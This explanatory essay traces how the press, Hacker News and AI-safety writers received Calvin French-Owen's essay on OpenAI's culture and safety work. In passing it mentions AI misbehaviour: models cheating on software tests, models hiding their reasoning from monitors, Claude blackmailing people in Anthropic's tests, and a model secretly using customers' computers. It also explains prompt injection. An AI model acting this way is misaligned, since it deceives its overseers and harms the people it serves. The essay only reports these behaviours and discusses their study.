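# How Calvin French-Owen's "Reflections on OpenAI" was received

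## The essay and how the press retold it

Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* is a long essay about working at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. French-Owen, a software engineer, published it on his website on 15 July 2025, three weeks after he left the company. Most of it describes how staff communicate, choose projects and ship software. One paragraph covers how many people there work on preventing harm from AI, which harms they focus on, and how little of that work they publish. Technology outlets retold the essay within days. Readers on X and the programmers' forum Hacker News argued over whether to believe him, and writers on AI safety discussed the paragraph on safety.

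French-Owen studied computer science at MIT, co-founded the data company Segment, and was its chief technology officer until the software company Twilio bought it in November 2020, according to the speaker biography in AI Council's *Technical Talks*. Shibu (2025) reported the price as $3.2 billion in *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*, written for Entrepreneur. He was later a visiting partner at Y Combinator, which funds startups. French-Owen joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left in June 2025, after helping to launch Codex, a coding agent that works through a programming task alone and returns code for review.

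French-Owen says he wrote the essay because there was plenty of noise about OpenAI but very little first-hand description of what the place feels like. His model was a similar essay by Nabeel Qureshi about the software company Palantir. He says he will reveal no trade secrets and calls his view "my little window". He reports no "personal drama" behind his departure. After running his own company, he found it hard to be one employee among 3,000, and he wanted a fresh start. He adds that the quality of the work might draw him back.

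### What French-Owen wrote

The essay begins with OpenAI's growth and links much of the rest to it. The company had a little over 1,000 staff when French-Owen joined and more than 3,000 a year later, when he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. He writes that everything breaks at that speed, including reporting lines, hiring and the way teams ship products. Nearly everyone in leadership was doing a very different job from the one they had held two or three years before. In a footnote, he attributes roughly 70% of leaders' departures to that change alone, but he gives no count to support the figure.

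Nearly all communication at OpenAI ran on Slack, a workplace chat service, and French-Owen received about ten emails in his time there. When he first asked about the plan for the next quarter, he was told that none existed ("though now it does", he adds). A few people would start a project without asking permission, and others joined if it looked promising. Three or four separate prototypes of Codex circulated before the company settled on a launch. On the whole he admires this way of working, calling OpenAI "very meritocratic" and praising how fast it changes direction. But he also says it left the code messy, with half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing queues and a central server program that had become "a bit of a dumping ground".

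He describes the company as very secretive. He could not tell outsiders in detail what he was working on, and Slack had separate workspaces with different permissions. The company guarded its revenue and spending figures even more closely. Even so, he regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before anyone had announced it internally. A friend of his joked that "this company runs on twitter vibes", and if a post about OpenAI went viral on Twitter, someone at the company would probably read it and think about it.

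The launch of Codex is the longest story in the essay. A team of about 17, eight of them engineers, went from the first lines of code to a public product in seven weeks, working until 11 or midnight most nights and through most weekends. Codex generated 630,000 pull requests (code changes submitted for review) in the 53 days after launch, according to a public tally that French-Owen cites. He wrote that the coding models of that summer could work alone for minutes but not yet for hours. That dates the essay, since by June 2026 he was writing about models that stay coherent across long-running tasks.

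French-Owen writes that however badly the press treats OpenAI, everyone he met there was "actually trying to do the right thing". He also warns against treating the company as having a single purpose. He compares its beginnings to Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, because OpenAI started as a group of scientists at the edge of their field. The group then produced a hugely popular consumer app by accident, and later set out to sell to governments and businesses. He says that people who joined at different stages want different things, and that those who have been there longest tend to see OpenAI as a research laboratory or a non-profit.

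### The safety paragraph

French-Owen writes that safety at OpenAI is "actually more of a thing than you might guess" from reading a lot of Zvi or LessWrong. LessWrong is an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of whether AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Zvi Mowshowitz writes a long weekly newsletter on AI and has criticised OpenAI's safety policies in detail. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he disputed several of the company's key assumptions but judged its document on the subject mostly very good.

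Having named the readers he wants to correct, French-Owen makes three claims:

- A large number of people at OpenAI work on safety systems.
- He saw more attention to what he calls practical risks than to theoretical ones. The practical risks are hate speech, abuse, political manipulation, biological weapons, self-harm and prompt injection (slipping instructions into a text so that an AI system reading it obeys them). The theoretical ones are an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and power-seeking by AI systems. Some people do work on these, he adds, but "it's not the focus".
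- Most of the safety work goes unpublished, and OpenAI "really should do more to get it out there".

The first claim is hard to use because French-Owen puts no number on "large", and "more than you might guess" depends on what the reader had guessed. LessWrong users had seen this kind of correction before. Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* set out to correct five beliefs about the company, and one commenter objected that basically nobody held three of them and that the post worked much like "safetywashing", making a company look safer than it is. French-Owen does not mention having worked on safety himself, and he is reporting what an engineer on other projects could see.

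The second claim has some outside support. French-Owen arrived in May 2024, the month OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which it had announced in 2023 to work out how to control AI smarter than people. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Jan Leike, who led the team, left in 2024 along with a handful of other safety staff. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, an account of those departures that draws on an interview with Leike, the team had numbered about 20, and safety work elsewhere in the company was broad but consisted mostly of everyday product safety with an easy business case. A newcomer that month would therefore have found roughly the balance that French-Owen describes.

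### What the coverage kept

Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, recommended the essay the day it came out. In a link post with the same title, Willison (2025) called it "absolutely crammed with detail" about a culture he had not seen described elsewhere. He chose extracts for engineers, covering the sprawling Python codebase, how chat messages shape even the company's internal software, and how a promising small experiment becomes part of a large training run. He left out the emails, the late nights and the safety paragraph.

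The general outlets focused on the workplace. The headline of Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* describes its contents fairly well. The site also published a second article on the essay, *An Engineer's Diary Reveals the Human Cost*, which covers only the Codex sprint. Thubron's *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*, for TechSpot, had a similar focus. NDTV's *Pretty Workable* (2025) led with the lack of email. Kevin Okemwa's *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution*, for Windows Central, put Slack in the headline and then went through the essay more or less in order. Apart from the sprint article, all of these mention the ten emails, as does Shibu's. None of them mentions the footnote on why leaders leave, or French-Owen's praise for OpenAI's practice of making its best models available to anyone.

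The six articles retell French-Owen's account with very little reporting of their own, so they add no support for it. None includes an interview with him, or quotes OpenAI or a second named employee on anything he claimed. The writers mostly added background. Shibu mentioned Meta's hiring of OpenAI researchers and the $40 billion that OpenAI had raised in March at a valuation of $300 billion. Okemwa opened with the company's dispute with Microsoft over its plan to become a for-profit business. Thubron came closest to adding new evidence, writing that unnamed "others" describe 12-hour days five days a week, or even 14-hour days six days a week, as common at OpenAI. He gives no source for this, and the essay does not support it. French-Owen described such hours for one team in one sprint, and wrote that some other teams move at "a much more consistent pace".

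The press retellings added mistakes. Shibu wrote that Codex had "reached" 630,000 engineers, but the essay's figure was for pull requests, as Gizmodo's second article correctly reported. NDTV changed "prompt injection" to "quick injection", apparently by substituting a synonym, and said French-Owen left because he was exhausted. His essay calls the sprint the hardest he had worked in nearly a decade, but it doesn't give tiredness as his reason for leaving.

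More often the writers left out a qualification. Gizmodo quoted the exchange about the missing roadmap but stopped just before "though now it does", and ended its article by telling readers that at OpenAI they might build the future "with no plan, no email, and perhaps, no sleep". Okemwa dropped the same words and concluded that the company seemed to run on a whim. Mowshowitz also dropped them, summing up the passage in his newsletter *AI #125* as "there is no plan". All three presented the lack of a roadmap as current, though French-Owen had described it as past. The retellings exaggerated less about Twitter. Gizmodo and Thubron both inferred that viral posts help decide what OpenAI builds. French-Owen wrote only that someone would consider such a post, and that staff still studied usage and growth figures, though he did rank the "vibes" as equally important.

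### Gizmodo's version of the safety paragraph

Three of the articles paraphrase the essay's paragraph on safety: Gizmodo's first article, Windows Central's and NDTV's. Gizmodo wrote the most about it, and its changes to the original are the easiest to follow line by line.

| French-Owen | Gizmodo |
|---|---|
| Safety is "more of a thing" than readers of Mowshowitz or LessWrong might guess | "a robust focus on AI safety" |
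| More focus on practical risks than on theoretical ones, as far as he saw | Quotes the comparison without its opening words, "Given the nature of OpenAI", after introducing the theoretical risks as "science fiction doomsday scenarios" |
| Some people do work on the theoretical risks | Left out |
| Most of the work is unpublished, and OpenAI should release more of it | Left out |

French-Owen compared OpenAI with its reputation among a particular group of critics. Gizmodo's writer left out that comparison and used the word "robust", a judgment French-Owen never made. The article also presents the safety work as an example of employees caring about doing the right thing. In the essay, the remark about good intentions comes several paragraphs earlier and is about OpenAI's treatment in the press. Joining the two passages makes the safety effort look like proof of good character.

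Gizmodo's phrase "science fiction" is a bigger change. French-Owen's word was "theoretical", which a reader could fairly take as a mild dismissal. But a risk can be theoretical simply because nobody has seen it happen yet, and he reports that some of his colleagues were working on these risks. Gizmodo's writer went on to assure readers that OpenAI is not full of mad scientists racing toward Skynet, the machine intelligence that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The writer described its staff as tired engineers trying to stop people from tricking a chatbot into producing "malicious code or harmful content". French-Owen's list doesn't mention malicious code, but it does include biological weapons, which Gizmodo had quoted one sentence earlier. An AI system that helped someone make such a weapon could contribute to a great many deaths, so his line between practical and theoretical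 risks does not separate everyday harms from catastrophic ones, although Gizmodo's version reads as though it does.

The omission in the last row of the table matters most. Gizmodo left out French-Owen's complaint that most of the work is unpublished, so readers did not learn that outsiders cannot check how much of it there is or how good it is. Without the complaint, nothing qualifies the praise. The cut is strange in an article about secrecy, because this was the one piece of secrecy French-Owen said OpenAI ought to change. Gizmodo did print the comparison between the two kinds of risk, so an attentive reader could still work out where the emphasis lay, but could not have inferred the complaint.

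The shorter paraphrases departed from the essay in the same way. Windows Central said that safety "remains a primary focus" for OpenAI, with a large number of people in "a dedicated group". French-Owen wrote neither. People who build safety systems may work in many different teams, and "remains" is an odd word to use a year after the company broke up its Superalignment team. NDTV said he refuted the charge that OpenAI was careless with "security", but he had offered an impression, which can't disprove a charge, and "security" usually means keeping intruders out. NDTV also said he saw a strong emphasis on practical risks "in addition to" long-term ones, though he had ranked practical risks higher. Thubron skipped the paragraph but, too, mentioned Skynet, contrasting the popular fear of OpenAI with French-Owen's good opinion of the people he met.

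All these changes make OpenAI look better. The cause is probably lack of space, since a writer with only two sentences for safety will keep the main claim and drop the reservations, which contained the criticism in French-Owen's paragraph. Mowshowitz, whom French-Owen had named, quoted the whole paragraph and replied that he could not judge work he had not seen. His was the only one of these retellings to include the complaint that OpenAI publishes too little of its safety work.

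## Whether readers on Hacker News and X trusted the account

The account calvinfo, presumably French-Owen's own, posted the essay to Hacker News. Ten hours later the post had 405 points and 222 comments, according to frontpage, an alternative site for viewing Hacker News. Only one other story on the front page had more points or comments. Some commenters called the essay brilliant and others called it a puff piece, but they argued much more about French-Owen's opinions than about his facts.

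In those first 222 comments, nobody disputed that OpenAI had grown from 1,000 to 3,000 staff, that it ran on Slack, or that the Codex team took seven weeks. One reader scoffed at a figure of 78,000 pull requests per engineer, thinking it meant that AI had written nearly all of OpenAI's code, then noticed that the figure covered everyone who used Codex. Others found the description familiar, including one who said it matched the culture of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, apart from the use of Slack. At least two commenters who said they worked at OpenAI corrected other readers but not French-Owen. This slightly supports his account, though employees of a secretive company have reasons not to contradict a former colleague in public.

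Several readers noticed that French-Owen didn't say how much OpenAI's own engineers used AI to write code, even though he had helped build a coding agent.

### What French-Owen stood to gain

The first comment in the thread called the essay "too good to be true" and wondered if OpenAI had planted it to help with recruiting, since Meta had just hired away some of its researchers. The commenter began with "Maybe I'm paranoid" and offered no evidence. The essay also mentions working until midnight and messy code, which a recruiter would probably have cut. Another reader thought French-Owen thanked his colleagues at the end because he didn't want to burn bridges. Someone replied that he had been willing to offend Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main investors, by writing that he would trust only three services on its cloud platform.

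A user called harmonic18374 argued more carefully that publicly criticising an employer can only hurt a career, while praise can only help. The user thought this was especially true at OpenAI, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was reputedly vengeful and French-Owen had said that the company watched social media. The user added that the essay put French-Owen's short stay in the best light and would keep investors and contacts friendly if he started another company.

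People who had worked with French-Owen defended him. A user called m00x, who had worked at Segment, pointed out that its sale had already made him rich, and said he had worked just as intensely there and always looked for the hardest problem. Another former colleague called him "one of the most authentic people i've worked with in tech". Among the doubters, harmonic18374 answered that rich people respond to incentives too, and another reader thought a wealthy founder had even more reason to stay polite, because the rich do business with one another. A third noted that Segment had come through Y Combinator, which Altman used to run, and said its founders look after each other.

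French-Owen's wealth is good evidence that he didn't need a job, but weaker evidence that he didn't want goodwill. He gave some support to the idea that he wanted it by writing that the work might draw him back to OpenAI. Still, a motive to flatter the company is not evidence that he did, and nobody in the thread pointed to a passage he had slanted to please anyone. His former colleagues could vouch for his sincerity, but he could be sincere and still be too generous about people he liked working with.

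Start-up employees usually earn their shares over several years and receive none until a first date known as the cliff. One commenter wrote that French-Owen had left "mere days" after his cliff and then passed the decision off as a wish for a fresh start, but conceded that this theory was "essentially speculation". "Mere days" doesn't quite fit the dates. He worked at OpenAI from May 2024 until late June 2025, so if his cliff came after the usual year, he stayed between three and eight weeks past it. He also left soon after launching Codex, which is a natural moment to go. tptacek, one of the thread's most active users, saw nothing cynical in leaving just after a cliff anyway, since a company that wants people to stay longer can set a later one.

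After that concession, a moderator told the critic that the original comment broke the site's rule about assuming good faith, and the critic promised to stop questioning the motives of featured writers. Because Hacker News discourages such suspicion, its readers may seem a little more trusting in the thread than they were.

Even if French-Owen did want to please OpenAI, that would cast much more doubt on some of his claims than on others. He could easily have overstated how well-meaning its staff were or how fairly it promoted them, and no outsider could prove him wrong. But he would have gained very little by inventing a headcount that 3,000 people could correct.

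### Whether OpenAI could punish criticism

Other readers thought French-Owen had no real choice but to be positive. One wrote that employees lose all their vested equity, meaning equity they have already earned, if they "talk negatively about OpenAI after leaving". Another concluded that the public would therefore hear only praise. A user called tedsanders, who said he worked at OpenAI, replied that the company had never enforced the rule, had since removed it, and had admitted it was a big mistake.

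OpenAI had certainly restricted what former employees could say. In May 2024 Vox journalist Kelsey Piper described an exit agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company, or even acknowledging the agreement. She wrote, in a passage that Willison (2024) reposted, that those who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose vested equity probably worth millions of dollars. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a survey of which former staff were free to speak, counted only seven people who had said publicly that the terms did not bind them, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan raised the clauses in a letter to Altman that year.

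OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's report. It told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where it had made the same promise in return, and said it would remove the wording from its standard exit papers. Quartz published a statement in which OpenAI said it had never taken away vested equity, even from people who didn't sign.

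That statement agrees with what tedsanders wrote, although both come from OpenAI's side. It also matters less than it may seem to, because a threat can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out. The dates matter more for French-Owen, who joined in the month that OpenAI dropped the terms the commenters described and left a year later. Unless the company broke its promise or he had one of the mutual agreements, he could criticise it without losing his shares.

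OpenAI was a private company, so employees could not sell their equity on a stock exchange. They mostly had to wait for a tender offer, a sale organised by the company in which investors buy from staff. A user called gwern asked how much the equity was worth if OpenAI could keep a critic out of those sales. tedsanders said OpenAI had fixed that as well. gwern then asked whether people could now sell to any buyer outside the official sales, and tedsanders replied: "No, that's still the same." Another employee said former staff had received full payouts in every tender offer, and called the questioning a witch hunt. A reader answered that the power to exclude people was still a threat, even if OpenAI had never used it.

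gwern's worry would have been well founded a year earlier. By June 2024 OpenAI had held three tender offers, and former employees typically sold months after current ones, CNBC (2024) reported. In at least two of them former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell $10 million. OpenAI shut out former staff who had gone to competitors. Its documents also contained a clause that some holders feared would let it buy back their shares whenever it liked, at a price it called fair market value.

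Later that month OpenAI changed most of this, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). It gave current and former staff the same sales limit, let people who worked for competitors take part, and said it would not enforce the buyback clause. Current employees would still have priority if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. Fortune (2024) reported that the looser rules applied to that December's tender offer, and raised the possibility that Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, could sell any OpenAI shares he owned. Former employees could also take part in a sale of about $7 billion that OpenAI completed in August 2026, according to 李's *IPO前再套现* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

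The commenter tedsanders was right about the rules, and gwern was right that OpenAI still decided when anyone could sell. Under the policy OpenAI announced, a former employee's selling limit did not depend on what they had said about the company. But somebody with a large share of their savings in OpenAI might stay polite just in case, under any written policy.

Owning shares is a simpler source of bias, and tedsanders conceded that people tend to speak well of companies they partly own. One reader recalled that after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, employees filled X with the slogan that OpenAI was nothing without its people, and attributed their unity to fear for their shares. tptacek agreed about the money but thought the staff had behaved reasonably, since they expected a payout on the scale of Google's and Altman's departure threatened it. If French-Owen kept his equity, he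 had the same interest in OpenAI's reputation as they did. That is a reason to discount his praise a little, but it doesn't support the claim that he was under a gag.

### Decent people and the company they work for

The best argument in the thread holds even if French-Owen was unbiased. He had written that everyone he met at OpenAI was trying to do the right thing. A user called hinterlands replied that this is true at almost every company that ends up making morally questionable decisions. Good people there, hinterlands argued, tell themselves that the money and power will go to good use, and that somebody worse would do the work if they didn't.

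One reader extended the point by quoting Jonathan Nightingale, who once accused Google of sabotaging the browser maker Mozilla. Nightingale said he knew and liked people at Google, but asked readers to "focus on the behaviour of the organism as a whole". Another reader wrote that individual employees can all do the right thing while the people above them steer the company somewhere bad. A third, who had worked in advertising technology, said the industry had come to seem harmless while they worked in it and looked wrong only after they left.

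A former employee of a casino software firm said that casinos have "fully shameless villains at the helm", but somebody at an online casino replied that they had yet to meet one. Either way, French-Owen's observation about kind colleagues could be accurate without being a defence of OpenAI. If such colleagues are common at harmful companies as well as good ones, meeting them gives an outsider almost no evidence about which sort OpenAI is.

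Readers also disagreed about how surprising his praise was. One, hinterlands, thought that former employees rarely speak well of a company, and that most who write about leaving blame the company for a bad fit. Others said that friendly farewells are normal, but people seldom share them because they are dull. One described a workplace where the chief executive shouted at people and fired some on the spot, yet staff wrote glowing posts because these helped them find their next job. The second group has the stronger argument, if only because readers are more likely to see bitter essays than pleasant ones, which spread less. Praise from a departing employee is therefore weak evidence, even when it is honest.

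### Merit, long hours and access

Some readers also doubted French-Owen's claim that OpenAI is "very meritocratic". One commenter said that companies that describe themselves as meritocratic or flat often have a hidden structure, and gave the example of Valve, a video-game company known for having no formal bosses. Two current or former Valve employees had compared working there to *Lord of the Flies*. When somebody asked if a top-down company would be any better, the reply was "If not better, certainly more honest". Another reader thought the fight between Altman and the board cast doubt on the claim that political skill counts for little at OpenAI.

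Valve is an imperfect comparison because OpenAI has managers and reporting lines, both of which French-Owen describes. He said only that political skill matters less there than it might elsewhere. But the objection does identify a limit of his account, since he arrived as a successful founder and was therefore badly placed to notice whose ideas get ignored.

The Codex sprint started the longest argument about working life. Some commenters thought such hours would inevitably lead to burnout, and one took French-Owen's departure after 14 months as a sign that they had. A few also objected on his family's behalf. tptacek agreed that nobody could keep up the pace, but knew people at OpenAI who had been through it and come out energised. Others said that burnout comes from a lack of control rather than from long hours, and one had their worst burnout in an easy job with no purpose. But one reader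 pointed out that people who love their work may find it hardest to stop. All of them were generalising from their own careers or their friends'. They all accepted French-Owen's account of the hours, but disagreed about whether to admire them.

French-Owen wrote that OpenAI "walks the walk" in spreading the benefits of AI, because anyone can use ChatGPT and most of its models soon become available to programmers. A user called jjani disagreed, citing differences between OpenAI and its competitors that other readers could look up. According to jjani, OpenAI made programmers verify their identity before using its most advanced models, while Anthropic and Google did not. Jjani added that OpenAI hid the step-by-step reasoning its models produce before they answer, while Anthropic showed it.

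One commenter defended OpenAI's decision to hide its models' reasoning, suggesting that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used OpenAI's output to train its own model. jjani answered that the same could happen to Anthropic, which showed its models' reasoning anyway. Another reader said that Anthropic had banned his accounts before he used them, so OpenAI was not the only company turning people away. A different critic argued that if AI does more harm than good, giving it away resembles handing out free samples of an addictive drug.

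French-Owen was contrasting OpenAI with companies that keep their best models for large customers on annual contracts, and jjani didn't dispute that anyone could open ChatGPT. But the comparison with Anthropic and Google weakens French-Owen's praise, because if competitors offered their models on easier terms, wide access was ordinary in the industry and OpenAI deserved no special credit for it.

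## How AI-safety commentators read the safety paragraph

Three early comments on Hacker News objected to the safety paragraph, and none had received a reply when frontpage copied the thread. The readers French-Owen had named discussed the paragraph at greater length in Mowshowitz's newsletter and on LessWrong.

### How much safety work OpenAI does

The Hacker News user vonneumannstan called French-Owen's opening claim, that safety is more of a thing than people might guess, "incredibly out of touch and borderline intentionally misleading". The user wrote that the leaders of OpenAI's safety teams had left or been fired, that the Superalignment team had been a "total bust", and that other employees had described a lack of support for safety work.

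All of that concerns who led the safety work and whether management backed it. French-Owen's claim was about how many people do the work, and a company can lose every head of safety while hiring dozens of engineers to build filters and run tests. The charge that he misled readers is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his paragraph, where he says that OpenAI does not focus on the risks the Superalignment team was set up to study. But "more of a thing" suggests that safety influences the company's decisions. A headcount can't show that, and the departures are better evidence on this point than his impression.

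Mowshowitz replied on 17 July 2025, two days after the essay came out, and was friendlier. He thought it "great to hear" that French-Owen had this impression, and could believe that OpenAI did a lot of safety work it never published. But he couldn't give the company credit for work he couldn't see, and said that keeping it private "risks blunting the value of the work".

How much value OpenAI loses by not publishing its safety work depends on the kind of work. A filter that stops ChatGPT from encouraging self-harm protects its users whether or not anybody outside knows how it works. OpenAI loses the most by not publishing research on how to keep control of very capable AI systems, which is the kind Mowshowitz cares about. Several companies are trying to build such systems, and a control method does the most good if all of them can use it and outsiders can look for its flaws.

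### Two meanings of "safety"

Mowshowitz wrote, "Their safety focus is not my safety focus." He focuses on what happens as AI systems become much more capable. His biggest criticisms of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, concerned its long-term implications.

On Hacker News, a user called reducesuffering raised the same point as an objection. The user argued that the paragraph "doesn't make any sense" because people who read a lot of Mowshowitz or LessWrong already associate "safety" with the danger of an intelligence explosion that produces AI with the wrong goals. In the user's view, French-Owen had confirmed any suspicion among these readers that OpenAI was doing little about it. The user contrasted this with a post on Altman's blog that called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

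French-Owen used "safety" broadly, to cover any serious harm an AI product might do, so his remark that practical risks get more attention describes how OpenAI divides a large safety effort. Many LessWrong readers use the word to mean preventing human extinction or a permanent loss of control, and they read the same remark as an admission that most of the effort goes elsewhere. Gizmodo could therefore use the sentence to reassure its readers, and reducesuffering could use it to accuse the company, without the two disagreeing about the work OpenAI does.

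Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who took part in the LessWrong discussion, granted that the forum's definition of "safety" is further from ordinary usage than OpenAI's. He still thought it was the more useful one to focus on "for making the future go well". French-Owen's claim can therefore be correct in everyday English without answering the people he addressed it to, because they use the word in the forum's sense. It corrects only those who thought that nobody at OpenAI worked on the theoretical risks.

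A third Hacker News critic, smeeger, went furthest, concluding from the safety paragraph that OpenAI should not be allowed to exist. In smeeger's summary, the safety teams mainly stop models from saying racist things and limit their help with "weapons of terror", while the safety of human-level AI is basically not a focus. Like Gizmodo, smeeger left out the people who do work on the theoretical risks, though for the opposite purpose.

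Smeeger also treated help with weapons as a minor matter, but the Altman passage that reducesuffering quoted gives a reason to take it seriously. Altman wrote that an engineered virus was more certain to happen than a disaster caused by superhuman AI, but unlikely to kill everyone. Somebody who accepts that ranking could reasonably assign more people to guarding against biological weapons than against power-seeking AI. Whether that balance is right depends on how soon power-seeking AI might arrive, and OpenAI's staff disagreed about that. The employee tedsanders told the thread that he had published a 100-page paper arguing that AI would probably not transform the economy by 2043, though he added that technology that might improve itself is harder to forecast. Colleagues who shared his view would have had less reason to prioritize the risk of an intelligence explosion.

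Another reader, imiric, made the opposite complaint, writing that AI companies love to talk about alignment and safety but ignore the spam and disinformation their products already make easier. French-Owen's list includes political manipulation, so he and imiric disagree about whether OpenAI works on that problem at all. Neither gave evidence that would settle this.

### Why the work stays unpublished

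Rauno Arike quoted the safety paragraph on LessWrong and asked what was stopping OpenAI from publishing its safety research. Arike thought Anthropic had shown that a company could release most safety research without giving away how its models work. Arike also thought that publishing it would improve OpenAI's reputation, at least on LessWrong.

Gao questioned the premise, replying that "most of the x-risk relevant research done at openai is published" and that the unpublished work was usually about practical risks. He added that "there just isn't that much xrisk stuff, period". When someone asked if he currently worked at OpenAI, he said he wouldn't comment so confidently if he didn't.

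This could be true even if, as French-Owen wrote, most of the safety work goes unpublished, as long as practical work makes up most of the total, which both men said it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI ran 100 safety projects, 90 on practical risks and ten on existential risk, and published 20 of the practical ones and eight of the others. It would have published 80% of its research on existential risk and still have kept 72 of the 100 projects to itself. Gao's version is worse news for LessWrong readers. French-Owen left open the possibility that OpenAI had valuable research it had yet to release, whereas Gao implied that it had little to release on existential risk, the subject those readers care about most.

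One participant suspected that OpenAI avoided publishing on existential risk because it didn't want to draw attention to the subject. But the same person said that a company trying to change the subject ought to publish more of its everyday safety work, and OpenAI didn't. Gao said he had never met any pushback. He thought people at OpenAI had little incentive to take up such research, and that the company valued putting safeguards into its products much more than writing papers.

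Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, replied that he had met pushback "in a few different projects and contexts unfortunately". Gao then said that his own experience was probably unusual, and that people he trusted had told him of cases where someone really had been blocked from publishing. He also said he was far more willing than most to ignore incentives, and expected fewer promotions and less respect for doing the alignment work he thought important.

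Adler did not say which projects he meant, so outsiders can't tell whether there were good reasons to object to them. But Gao's concession is strong evidence, because he was a current employee with nothing obvious to gain by making it. It also weakens his first answer. If people expect trouble or a stalled career, many will never begin projects on existential risk, and those projects won't show up as unpublished work. OpenAI could therefore publish nearly all the research its staff finish on the subject and still be discouraging them from working on it.

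Others in the discussion suggested more ordinary reasons for not publishing:

- Writing up research is hard work. One essayist said he finishes only about a third of the pieces he has ideas for, often after dozens of hours of research, and he has no hostile lawyers to worry about.
- Some results could help people misuse AI. One commenter compared publishing them to a security company handing out samples of malware.
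- Safety work can make a better product. A company that learned how to stop its coding models from cheating on software tests would have a good reason not to tell competitors.
- The work might look bad. It could be less impressive than outsiders expect, or include things that most people wouldn't call safety.
- Lawyers might use preliminary figures against the company in court.
- Future models might learn from the papers. After reading about experiments that monitor a model's supposedly private reasoning, a model might stop writing its real reasoning there.

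The person who proposed several of these reasons guessed that such patterns explained more than 80% of the decisions, but admitted having no way to confirm it. Most of the reasons would also apply to Anthropic, which by Arike's account published more, so they can't explain why the two companies differ. Gao's explanation can account for the difference because it concerns what OpenAI in particular rewards. He said the company explicitly encouraged safety research that also makes its models more capable, and that colleagues were confused when he said he would rather avoid that side effect. If much of OpenAI's safety research improves its products, the company has more commercial reason than most to keep it private.

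### Barton-Cooper on "safety hoarding"

Rich Barton-Cooper's *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) took the discussion beyond OpenAI. Barton-Cooper, then on the MATS research training programme, used "safety hoarding" to mean holding back important safety research for commercial reasons. A company might do this to be known as the only safe one, or to be ready for a strict new law before its competitors. It might also hide a technique that works but costs too much to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company hadn't adopted it.

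He was confident that leading AI companies keep some safety research to themselves but "much less confident" about why, and he called parts of his post speculative. He thought most of that research probably went unpublished for harmless reasons, such as lack of time.

Barton-Cooper's evidence about OpenAI overlaps with what others had already cited. He drew on French-Owen's paragraph and the comments by Gao and Adler, so his post doesn't independently confirm either. He added two anonymous former employees as sources. One, a policy researcher, told him that getting approval to publish had become harder over the past few years, especially for papers that describe a problem without solving it. The other, a former member of the technical staff, said the Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish while it existed. Barton-Cooper also credited OpenAI with releasing a warning about training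 that leads models to hide their reasoning, a topic on the theoretical side of French-Owen's distinction between practical and theoretical risks.

Other AI companies also left research unpublished. Barton-Cooper cited a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Two Anthropic researchers told him they were largely free to publish, but that not everything was worth the effort.

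He cited self-driving cars as another industry where hoarding happens. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry and found that companies keep crash data private partly because they think it gives them an edge. He acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because a company must show that a driverless car is safe before putting it on the road, while AI companies faced no such test for their chatbots. Knowledge about safety is therefore worth more to a carmaker than to OpenAI.

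A commenter raised a better objection, that business customers will pay for a model that doesn't leak their data but have little reason to pay extra for one less likely to cause human extinction, because that danger falls on everybody whichever model they buy. Hoarding would therefore make commercial sense mainly for research on practical risks. Barton-Cooper answered that practical risks and extinction risks are hard to separate, since a model that secretly uses a customer's computers for its own purposes is both a nuisance to the customer and a warning of something worse. The commenter agreed with the example, but the main objection still holds, and it fits Gao's report that the unpublished work was mostly practical.

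Publishing can also bring bad press. One reader recalled that newspapers vilified Claude after Anthropic released tests in which the model blackmailed people, and that the company seemed to have been punished for its openness. Another thought Anthropic had presented some of this behaviour as a feature, but a third quoted the original report, which called it concerning.

### Critics and "twitter vibes"

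Mowshowitz also found the essay's remark about "twitter vibes" useful. "Sounds like I should get my OpenAI-related stuff onto Twitter more", he wrote. He told readers who cared about the company's conduct to "fight in the vibe wars".

He also worried about OpenAI paying attention to Twitter. He suspected that some of what circulates there comes from organised influence campaigns, and said that hordes of people on the site were devoted to obnoxious fights over mood. OpenAI would be exposed to both, so he thought it crucial that somebody choose carefully what to read.

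On Hacker News, harmonic18374 had read the same passage as a reason for former employees to keep quiet. Both readings can be right, since a newsletter writer wants OpenAI to notice his criticism and a former employee may not want that. But there is little evidence for either. French-Owen gave no example of a post that changed a safety decision, and another Hacker News user, pyman, doubted that OpenAI used Twitter for anything more than measuring how people felt after a release.

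### What OpenAI published and did afterwards

OpenAI had published a good deal about its safety policies before the essay appeared. Mowshowitz had called its recent openness about its plans "extremely helpful and refreshing". In its *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025 at the latest, OpenAI promised not to release a model with certain dangerous abilities until it had reduced the risks enough. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. The framework is the best check on French-Owen's paragraph because OpenAI wrote it before he left. It confirms that the company had formal rules for severe risks, but it doesn't show how many people carry them out or how well. It is also separate from the unpublished work French-Owen had in mind.

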